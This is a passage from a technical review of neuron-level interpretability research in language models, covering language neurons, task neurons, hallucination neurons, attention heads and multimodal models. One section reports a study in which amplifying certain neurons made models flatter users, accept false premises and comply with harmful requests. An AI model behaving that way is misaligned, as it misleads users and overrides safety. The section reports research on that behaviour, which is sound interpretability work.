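In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a paired intervention on LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average. It scored above 90 for most major European languages, but only 28.7 for Kazakh, 27.4 for Georgian, 20.8 for Maltese and 7.6 for Tibetan, where the intervention had practically no effect. Gurgurov and colleagues had also found it harder to force output in less common languages, and suggested that the model represents these languages weakly or less distinctly.

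Weak ability can't fully explain why raising the selected neurons didn't make the model write relevant answers in Georgian and Maltese. When the question ended with an English instruction to answer in the target language, the model scored 80.3 for Georgian and 68.7 for Maltese, so it could evidently write relevant answers in both. Tibetan is different, because instructions also worked badly there.

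On average, instructions scored about 67, below the neuron method. This comparison is probably biased against instructions. *CLaS-Bench* reports each steering method at its best setting, whereas the instructions had no strength or layer to tune. The instruction to answer in English scored 7.1, so it almost never worked on questions in other languages, which is odd for a model trained to follow instructions.

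### Neurons or a direction in the residual stream

The best method in *CLaS-Bench* scored 84.5 without selecting neurons. It averaged the residual stream over text in each language, took the difference between the averages for two languages, and added that vector to the stream while the model generated text.

This method has more in common with neuron steering than one might expect. Because each neuron's value scales its output weights $v_i$, adding $m_i$ to the value of every neuron in a set $S$ changes the layer's output by

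$$\sum_{i\in S} m_i v_i$$

which is the same vector for every token. Adding to neurons in one layer is therefore a way of adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. (If the program adds to the gate values instead, the change also depends on each neuron's second projection.) That may be why the two methods fail on the same languages: the residual-stream method also scored below 45 for Kazakh, Georgian, Maltese and Tibetan.

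*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) makes a similar comparison on the translation task with the unnamed target language. Its method overwrites 400 of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates in one layer of Llama-2-7B, and needs only 50 sentences to choose them. The success rate multiplied by BLEU is 16.6 for this method, 15.1 for Tang and colleagues' neurons and 7.8 for Kojima and colleagues'.

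When neuron steering works, it shows that the selected neurons can together push the residual stream in a direction that later layers use as a language signal, but it doesn't show that each neuron has that role. In a study of antonyms in several languages, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-related neurons but none that controlled the output language by itself.

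### Trying to improve weaker languages

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether these neurons can be used to improve a model's performance on a task in another language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English, then tested them in languages for which they had used no task data. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it must answer a question by copying text from a passage. They chose languages with low scores on these tests, including Chinese, which has plenty of training text.

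During the test, they replaced the values of the target language's neurons with the mean, with a high value (the 90th percentile) or with zero. These are the results for neurons selected by LAPE, as per cent correct on XNLI and per cent exactly matching the reference answer on XQuAD:

| Task | Model | Language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
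| XNLI | Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| XNLI | Llama 3.1 | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XNLI | Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| XNLI | Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 |
| XNLI | Mistral Nemo | Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| XQuAD | Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD | Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
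| XQuAD | Llama 3.1 | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |
| XQuAD | Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 |
| XQuAD | Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 38 | 35 | 37 | 22 |
| XQuAD | Mistral Nemo | Chinese | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 |

No gain on XNLI reached one point, and the few gains on XQuAD came alongside some very large losses. In the best result, mean replacement raised Llama's Chinese score from 56 to 61, using neurons chosen by another selection method. That method picks neurons that are often highly active in the target language, even if they are just as active in others, so a gain from it is weak evidence about language-specific neurons.

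Mondal and colleagues then trained the selected neurons. They used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. A mask $M$ of ones and zeros limited the correction to the chosen neurons:

$$W' = W + M\odot(BA)$$

On XNLI with Llama 3.1, Vietnamese accuracy was 80.2% after training the English neurons and 80.1% after training the Vietnamese neurons, both sets together, or ten random neurons per layer. The original accuracy was 80.5%. Hindi and Urdu accuracy varied just as little.

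This null result is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. Every version also trained the attention layers, which Mondal and colleagues suggest was already enough for the task. The training text was also all English, and because Vietnamese neurons are mostly inactive on English, it could do little to adapt them to Vietnamese. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, two other teams reported improvements from training selected neurons, one in translation and the other with limited language data. A better test would freeze the attention layers, train on Vietnamese text, and compare the results of training Vietnamese neurons with those of training an equal number of other neurons from the same layers.

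### Why replacement did not help

Mondal and colleagues think the neurons serve several purposes at once, so overwriting them destroys information the task needs. Superposition makes this plausible, and the six-point loss for Hindi in Mistral Nemo fits it. But most XNLI scores hardly changed, and we would expect clear drops in general if these neurons were important for comparing sentences.

The damage was mainly on XQuAD, where the model has to write its answer in the target language. For Mistral Nemo in Chinese, mean replacement cut exact matches from 47% to 24%, but a score for partial overlap with the right answer only fell from 74.9 to 74.0. The model apparently still found the right part of the passage but failed to reproduce it exactly. One explanation is that these neurons mostly help to produce words in the language, and fixing their values makes the wording less precise.

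Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting neurons to zero does little harm. This holds for XNLI and for their alternative selection method, but zeroing LAPE neurons lowered XQuAD scores by 9 to 33 points in all six cases. One could test their explanation directly by checking whether the neurons' values differ between Vietnamese sentence pairs that agree and pairs that contradict each other. If they don't, the neurons carry little of the information that XNLI requires.

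Gurgurov and colleagues got more positive results by adding to the neurons' values in models they had not trained on the task. They report mostly neutral or modestly positive effects, with improvements of up to 10–20% and more consistent gains in translation and question answering than in XNLI. But results in Hindi and Urdu improved with nearly every language's neurons, including those of unrelated languages, which is hard to attribute to a better command of Hindi. Boosting random neurons by similar amounts would show whether the language of the neurons matters.

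### Adding capacity where the neurons are

Li and Yanaka (2026), in *NeuronMoE*, use neuron counts to plan an extension of a model to a new language. They add new feed-forward networks, called experts, to each layer of Llama-3.2-3B and train them on two billion tokens of Greek, Turkish or Hungarian. To decide how many experts each layer gets, they count the neurons $S_l$ in layer $l$ that Kojima and colleagues' method selects for English or the new language, and scale the count to between one and six:

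$$E_l = 1+\mathrm{round}\left(5\cdot\frac{S_l-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}\right)$$

For Greek, this gave 49 experts, mostly in the first layer and some of the last ones. An older method, LayerMoE, uses the similarity between languages in the attention layers and assigned 84. These are the Greek scores after all training:

| Model | Experts | ARC | Belebele | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
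| Original | – | 31.9 | 65.2 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| LayerMoE | 84 | 37.5 | 67.3 | 52.4 | 44.1 |
| NeuronMoE | 49 | 35.0 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 43.7 |

The smaller model kept much of the improvement on three tests, but it scored below LayerMoE on all four and below the original model on Belebele. It also trailed LayerMoE on every Turkish and Hungarian test. Li and Yanaka ran each experiment once and did not compare different ways of placing the same number of experts, so we can't tell whether the neuron counts helped or whether 49 experts would do about as well wherever they were placed.

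The neuron account looks even weaker for the first layer, which got the most experts. It got six because it had 342 selected neurons, but 322 of these were selected for English and only 21 for Greek. The method also ignores which neurons were selected once it has counted them. At most, the results support a claim about layers, namely that the middle ones need less new capacity.

### Merging separately trained translators

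Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, give better evidence about layers. They trained a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, then combined the copies' weights into a single model without further training.

When all four copies translated into English, the best merged model averaged 22.1 BLEU, compared with 32.6 for the separate copies and 10.8 for the original model. When the copies translated from English into four different languages, the best merged model averaged 3.6, compared with 18.2 for the separate copies and 2.3 for the original model.

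Gain and colleagues conclude that the copies use largely the same neurons, rather than each having developed its own set for its language. They measured how often each neuron in a layer was active and compared these patterns between copies using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The similarity was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers.

That rules out a wholesale division of the network, but not a small group of specialised neurons. If 995 of a layer's 1,000 neurons were active on 25% of tokens in both copies, and the other five were active on 60% in one copy and 2% in the other, the similarity would still be about 0.987.

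Restoring layers gave a clearer result. Gain and colleagues took the best merged model for translation out of English and restored its last five layers from the copy trained on the target language, which doubled the average BLEU from 3.6 to 7.2. Restoring five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2, no more than restoring the last layer alone did. The final layers therefore matter for producing a particular language. But each restored layer includes its attention part and all of its neurons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the language-specific ones. A further experiment could do that by restoring only those neurons and comparing the result with restoring an equal number of other neurons from the same layers.

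### Choosing a language and being good at it

*Neural FOXP2* (2026) treats "language improvement" as selecting which language the model uses. Its method makes Hindi or Spanish the default when the prompt only weakly indicates a language, while trying to limit losses on other tasks. This is a more modest aim than making the model better at Hindi, and it fits the evidence from steering much better.

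Kojima and colleagues' translation experiment most clearly separates control of the output language from translation quality. When the prompt didn't name a language, raising the activations of Llama-2-7B's German neurons increased BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7, because the model started writing German. When the prompt asked for German, 96% of the output was in German without steering. Raising the same neurons' activations brought that to 99%, but BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4. Japanese BLEU similarly fell from 24.3 to 19.7. Steering improved translations only when the prompt didn't name the language, and naming the language produced much better translations than steering did.

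## Contrasting and removing task neurons: how abilities are divided inside a model

Researchers can translate a French text into German and keep its content the same, so a neuron that responds differently to the two versions is probably responding to the language. Tasks can't be matched this way. An addition problem and a question about someone's feelings differ in vocabulary, instructions and answer format, which may be a number, a word or the letter of an option. A neuron that matters only for the addition problem might therefore help the model add or just help it write digits.

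Removing neurons has the same problem, because a model can fail a test by losing an ability or by no longer answering in the expected form. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested seven models on three sets of legal questions and on maths, medicine, translation and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. For each task, they set to zero the 0.5% of neurons with the highest estimated contribution to the right answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PIQA fell from 78.8% to 0%, but only to 72.6% when random neurons were removed. Each PIQA question has two answer options, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still be right about half the time. A score of zero almost certainly means that the model had stopped giving valid answers.

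Some of the unmodified models had the same problem. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.2% on PIQA, and removing random neurons raised that to 38.9%. Removing neurons at random can't have improved the model's knowledge of physics, so these scores must depend heavily on whether it answers in the right format.

### The first task neurons

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, carried out one of the earlier broad searches for task neurons, in Llama-2-7B and BLOOM. They scored each neuron by

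$$\left|a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's value and $L$ is the loss on the task. This estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's value were zero. They selected the top 10% of neurons for each of twelve tasks, half of which involved classifying text and half writing it. In one experiment, they removed these neurons from a Llama-2 model that they had already trained on the tasks. In another, they started from the original model and trained only these neurons. The table gives average scores.

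| Experiment | Neurons | Classification | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | None | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Removal | Random 10% | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Removal | Selected 10% | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Training | None | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Training | Random 10% | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Training | Selected 10% | 83.2 | 37.0 |

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the selection method partly explains their advantage in training. A neuron scores high only if it is active and the loss is sensitive to its value, and its weights receive large gradients under the same conditions.

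It's less clear that the neurons are specific to a task, because the score doesn't compare tasks. A neuron that the model needs for every task will rank high for all of them. Onami and colleagues, whose score has the same limitation, found that 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons selected for a task in Llama-3.1-8B were selected for all seven tasks, while no neurons were selected for all seven in GPT-OSS-20B.

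Removing even a small number of shared neurons can damage many tasks. Only 316 of Qwen3-8B's 5,529 selected neurons were common to all seven tasks, yet removing the neurons selected for one task brought performance on that task and nearly all the others close to zero. In every model, when Onami and colleagues kept the shared neurons and removed only the rest of those selected for a task, the damage was limited to that task. So these models have neurons that matter mainly for one task, but ranking neurons by their importance for that task isn't enough to find them.

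Leng and Xiong also argue that overlap between tasks' neurons helps a model generalise. As they trained a larger share of the selected neurons, the model generally improved on tasks outside the training set, and the overlap with those tasks' neurons grew. But any larger set of neurons overlaps more with any other set, so the improvement could come from training more of the model. Training sets of the same size with different amounts of overlap would tell the two explanations apart.

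### Pairs of nearly identical sentences

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long handled this kind of problem by comparing sentences that differ in one respect. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted three of their experiments for GPT-2-XL in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*. The first concerned the causes that verbs imply. People expect "Gary scared Anna because..." to continue with something about Gary, and "Gary feared Anna because..." with something about Anna. The second tested whether the model, like people, takes invented names that end in a vowel (Pelcra) to be more feminine than those that end in a consonant (Pelcrad). The third tested whether it links words like "bouba" with round shapes and words like "kiki" with spiky ones.

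The team used half of the sentences to select neurons and the other half to test the effect of changing those neurons. The numbers below are the average difference between the model's raw scores for the expected word and the alternative, so zero means no preference.

| Test | Unchanged | Top 5 removed | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | Top 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs and causes | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 3.47 |
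| Names and gender | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.13 |

On the shape test, the unchanged model had no reliable preference (0.13), and removing the top neurons had a negligible effect. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model has specialised neurons only for the abilities it displays.

The first half of that conclusion has reasonable support, although the evidence for names is weak, with only 16 pairs and a preference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The second half is close to automatic, because removing neurons could hardly reduce a preference the model didn't have. Both of the successful tests also seem to end in a choice between "he" and "she", so some of the neurons may handle pronouns in general. Removing the neurons selected for verbs and then running the test on names would show how many do.

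### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues used paired problems on a much larger scale. Their 46 tasks cover four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They counted a model's results on a task only if it solved both versions in at least 60% of the pairs. Guessing would solve both in 25% of pairs.

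They selected neurons by attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between a neuron's values on the two problems in a pair by $\partial D/\partial a_i$, the rate at which the gap between the two answers' scores changes with the neuron's value. One pair is "132 − 129 =", where the answer is 3, and "130 − 129 =", where it is 1. Three made-up neurons would score as follows:

| Neuron | Value on 132 − 129 | Value on 130 − 129 | $\partial D/\partial a_i$ | Attribution |
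|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only neuron A both distinguishes the problems and affects the answer. C distinguishes them but has almost no effect on the answer. B might respond to the minus sign, and the model might add instead of subtracting if B were removed, but B scores zero because both problems contain a minus sign. The method therefore excludes neurons that only help the model produce a number, which solves much of the format problem. However, it also misses any neuron that performs the same necessary step in both problems.

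Han and colleagues measured values at the last token before the answer and added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about 1,000. They then selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The totals don't show any variation from one problem to the next, which Wang and colleagues found to be large when they compared languages.

The overlap between two tasks' neurons, measured by Jaccard similarity, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In another experiment, while the model worked on one task, a second task's neurons were set to the values they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

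| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The "language neurons" here help the model with grammar and word meaning, for example in choosing "are" after "the keys" or recognising that sapphires are gems. They differ from the language-specific neurons that LAPE selects, because the tasks are in English and the selection doesn't compare English with other languages. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so a few neurons that track grammatical number could account for much of the overlap in this domain.

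The averages over all domains depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain loss would be about 19 points, still roughly eight times the loss in other domains, so the division doesn't depend on formal reasoning's large share.

### How strong is the division?

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have a modular organisation that mirrors the human brain, which uses partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and thinking about other minds. The claim of modularity has better support than the comparison with the brain.

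Tasks in the same domain share more of their top neurons than tasks in different domains do, but the overlap is still small. A Jaccard similarity of 12.9% within a domain means that two tasks with equally many top neurons share about 23% of them. Tasks from different domains share about 6%, far more than the 0.1% expected if the sets were random. A "module" in this sense is a tendency for related tasks to share some of their important neurons, though most are not shared.

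The division is also sharpest among the highest-scoring neurons. Overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. Some of this decline is inevitable, because larger sets overlap more anyway. But the damage from replacing neurons also became less specific. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points in other domains.

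The large accuracy losses also depend on the replacement value. Giving neuron A the value 0.5 while the model works on 132 − 129 does more than remove information, since it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is actively misleading. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with each neuron's average value and with zero:

| Domain | Value from the other problem | Average value | Zero |
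|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The numbers are accuracy losses within each domain. Losses in other domains were smaller with every method, so the division between domains still holds. But the model usually still solves the problem when these neurons carry no useful information, so it must have other ways to reach the answer. The headline figure of 25.9 points reflects how strongly the neurons can influence the answer more than how much the model needs them.

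The evidence for a separate module is weakest for social reasoning. Removing social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, while removing neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The drop from removing social neurons also did not differ significantly between social tasks and tasks in other domains.

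### Vocabulary, answers and ability

Grouping tasks by neuron overlap matched the four domains more closely than grouping them by the similarity of their prompts. Han and colleagues compared the two because shared vocabulary might explain why tasks in the same domain use the same neurons. Problems about feelings mention people, for example, and problems about physics mention objects. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of four measures of prompt similarity, which came from a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39.

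With prompt similarity taken into account, belonging to the same domain raised overlap by an estimated 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations under three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 under the sentence-comparison model. So the domains matter beyond the wording of the prompts, though perhaps not by much.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. A neuron that raises the score for "3" whenever the model is about to answer 3 would get a high attribution on any task with numerical answers, whatever the reasoning behind them. That could explain part of the overlap between arithmetic and code, because the answer to several code tasks is the number a program prints. In other code tasks, the answer is a word, such as "apple" or "banana". If arithmetic also shares neurons with the tasks that have word answers, the overlap probably reflects a common kind of reasoning. If it shares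 them only with the tasks that have numerical answers, the neurons may just help to produce numbers. Han and colleagues already have the data to check this.

Han and colleagues used the small version of GPT-2 as another control. It solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the reasoning domains, mostly because it preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, but this effect was weaker than in any of the large models and nearly disappeared without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules appear only when a model can do the tasks.

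That is plausible, and this test is better than the one on GPT-2-XL, because even a model that fails at a task could have shown overlapping neurons. But GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, so its size could explain the result. Copies of one large model saved at different points in training would be a better comparison, since they differ in ability but not in size.

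### Like the brain?

Han and colleagues tested whether the tasks fall into the four domains on their own by grouping them automatically by neuron overlap. The groups largely matched the domains, but the researchers had set the program to form exactly four. A division into three or seven groups might have been equally natural, for example one that separates arithmetic from logic.

Some of the tasks are near-copies of each other, which will raise the overlap within a domain. Eight of the formal tasks are arithmetic problems that use either addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Han and colleagues note that researchers have not tested many of the tasks on human brains, so their placement in a domain is a well-motivated hypothesis.

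*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) found a less clear division using different tasks. It compared five formal tasks, which involve the rules and forms of language, with five functional tasks, which involve using language, for example to reason. It looked at each task's circuit, meaning the parts of the model that the task depends on and the connections between them. If language had its own module, the circuits for the formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the rest. The two groups overlapped little, but the formal tasks did not share a single region. Language may look more unified in Han and colleagues' results because six of their eight language tasks came from a single collection of grammar tests.

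Han and colleagues argue more broadly that brains and language models developed the same division independently, much as bats and birds both evolved wings, so it may be a general feature of intelligent systems. Saving energy could explain the division in brains, but not in language models, because nothing in their training penalises the use of many neurons. The researchers suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other, but they haven't tested this. Brains and language models are also less independent than bats and birds, because the models learn from text that people wrote. People tend to write about physics and feelings in different words and different places, and a model might separate the two because its training text does.

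The results also reveal little about activation patterns, because Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. A neuron in the arithmetic set might respond to all kinds of ordinary text. Running the models on a varied corpus and checking when these neurons are active would show whether activations alone are enough to identify them.

### "Good" and "bad" neurons

One experiment suggests that high activation is a poor way to find task neurons. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) developed NeuronLLM, a method for finding neurons that help with a task ("good") and neurons that hinder it ("bad"). They tested it on recognising names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and common-sense reasoning, using four-option multiple-choice questions.

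NeuronLLM shuffles each question's options three times, so that a neuron can't score well just by making the letter A more likely. It then measures how each neuron affects the probability of the correct option compared with the other three. Making all four letters equally more likely doesn't raise a neuron's score, which removes another way to confuse format with ability. NeuronLLM also averages the derivative at 16 points between zero and the neuron's actual value, so it relies less on a straight-line estimate than attribution patching does.

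The team then changed a total of 100 neurons, about 0.03% of those in the 7B models, by doubling their values or setting them to zero. To weaken a model, they set good neurons to zero, doubled bad ones, or did both. To strengthen it, they did the reverse. The table shows the average change as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Model | Weakened: good only | Weakened: bad only | Weakened: both | Strengthened: both |
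|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 42.1 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 16.7 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 46.0 | 28.9 | 54.2 | 22.8 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 22.8 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

When the team instead chose the 100 neurons with the highest activations to remove, accuracy in LLaMA 2-7B fell by no more than 1% on any task. But this is a weak way to select neurons by activation, because it doesn't account for whether a neuron is more active on one task than on others. A score like LAPE, calculated across tasks, would have been a fairer comparison.

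The advantage of changing both kinds of neuron is probably a little inflated, because Li and colleagues tried mixtures from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best result. Still, the choice of mixture can't easily explain the large effect of doubling bad neurons alone. That effect shows that searching only for helpful neurons will miss some influential ones.

"Bad" is a misleading name for these neurons, because the team found that the same neuron can help with one task and hinder another. The suppression neurons in GPT-2 suggest how this might work. A neuron that lowers the probability of a group of words helps when those words are wrong and hurts when one of them is right. It does the same thing in both cases, so calling it "bad" means only that its effect doesn't suit the task.

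### Neurons for hallucination

A similar question arises with neurons that researchers associate with hallucination, which is when a model gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for them in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters:

1. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly.
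2. They measured each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the layer's whole output, and averaged this over the tokens that contain the actual answer. They did the same for the remaining tokens as a control.
3. They trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights in the classifier to zero.
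4. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

Fewer than 0.1% of neurons qualified. On new TriviaQA answers, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also beat the random ones on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy ranged from 97% in Llama-3.3-70B to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons did better. The classifiers still worked on versions of the models from before instruction tuning, so the neurons' link with false answers seems to arise in pre-training.

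Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' values by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in when a user wrongly objected, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, which would include inventing answers.

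Two later studies suggest that the neurons are less special. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers on six kinds of question in five models. They measured the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.783 on the kind of question used in training and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons.

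But their domains include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code. A wrong label on such a task is a mistake, but most people wouldn't call it a hallucination. The answer format also changes with the domain, while Gao and colleagues' general and biomedical questions both ask for short facts. The poor transfer may therefore come from the variety of tasks as much as from separate mechanisms for inventing facts.

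In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using only factual questions. The classifiers again detected false answers, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on a set of web questions. However, 19 of the 22 H-neurons in Gemma correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected.

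This can happen because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, $|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots$, so it is the same whether one neuron has a weight of 1 or two near-copies have 0.5 each. The classifier then tends to keep whichever copy fits the training sample slightly better and drop the other. A penalty on squared weights is smaller when the copies share the weight, since $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is half of $1^2$. When Cavus and colleagues switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the H-neurons were still among the top neurons. Resampling the training data also changed the selection considerably, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions.

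Setting the H-neurons to zero had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after removing random neurons from the same layers. In the medical model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues count these drops as support for a causal role because they were statistically significant. But it is odd that accuracy fell, since removing neurons that cause false answers ought to raise it.

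Over-compliance could explain it, because a less compliant model may refuse more often and their scoring counts a refusal as wrong. They did not repeat the tests of compliance, so the original claim about behaviour still stands, but little evidence remains that hallucination depends on these particular neurons. Counting refusals separately from false answers would show whether removing the neurons makes the model more honest or just slightly worse.

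### A few attention heads can disable a task

All of these studies look for abilities in feed-forward neurons, but a model can also lose an ability when those neurons are intact. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed attention heads. A head is a unit in the attention part of a layer, and it copies information from some tokens to others. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

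To find the important heads, the team switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's effect. The regression has the same kind of penalty as the H-neuron classifiers, but the penalty is less of a problem here because the team chose the groups at random, so no two heads were consistently on or off together. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the five most important heads for each task.

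| Model | Maths word problems | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 |

Average accuracy on four general tests never fell by more than 3.7 points. The table gives little support to Bair and colleagues' claim that larger models localise their abilities more strongly, since the largest Qwen model lost the least in maths and the smallest lost the most in code.

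In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the damage in maths came from removing two attention heads, which alone lowered accuracy by 35 points. Earlier research that Bair and colleagues cite found that one head tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The heads therefore seem to fetch the numbers, and without them the neurons that do the arithmetic lack their inputs. The accuracy loss alone doesn't show whether the model failed to fetch the numbers or failed to add them.

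Test format also complicates these results. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered accuracy almost to chance on a general exam and a test of hazardous knowledge, but largely spared other tests. The two tests share little subject matter, but both consist of multiple-choice questions about facts, so Bair and colleagues suggest that the head helps answer that type of question. They also found "universal" heads in the first two layers. Removing these hurt performance on many tasks and often made the model repeat itself.

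The important heads are not enough to perform a task either, since the model did poorly when the team kept them but removed most of the others. The team describes abilities as localised in heads "rather than individual neurons", but they searched only among heads and did not compare them with neurons. One could make that comparison in Llama-3.1-70B, or another model that Han and colleagues studied, by removing the maths heads and checking whether the arithmetic neurons still take different values on 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. If the difference disappears, the heads and neurons carry out successive steps in the same calculation.

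## Contrasting images and text: neurons in multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images or sound as well as text. A photograph of a horse and the word "horse" can lead such a model to the same answer, but they enter it in very different forms, so many neurons will respond differently to images and text even if they have no special role in processing either. Researchers have to separate these side effects of input format from real specialisation.

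### How an image reaches a language model

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns them into vectors. A projection then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. The language model receives the resulting image tokens in the same sequence as the question's tokens and processes both with the same neurons.

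Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a very simple multimodal model, which connects the text-only model GPT-J to an image encoder through a single layer of weights. According to *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), the encoder divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and produces 1,024 numbers for each. The layer then converts each patch's numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as GPT-J's word vectors.

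The image tokens did not correspond to words, though. The words closest to each image token described the picture no better than the words closest to random vectors did, so the translation from picture to word must happen inside the language model.

### Differences that have nothing to do with content

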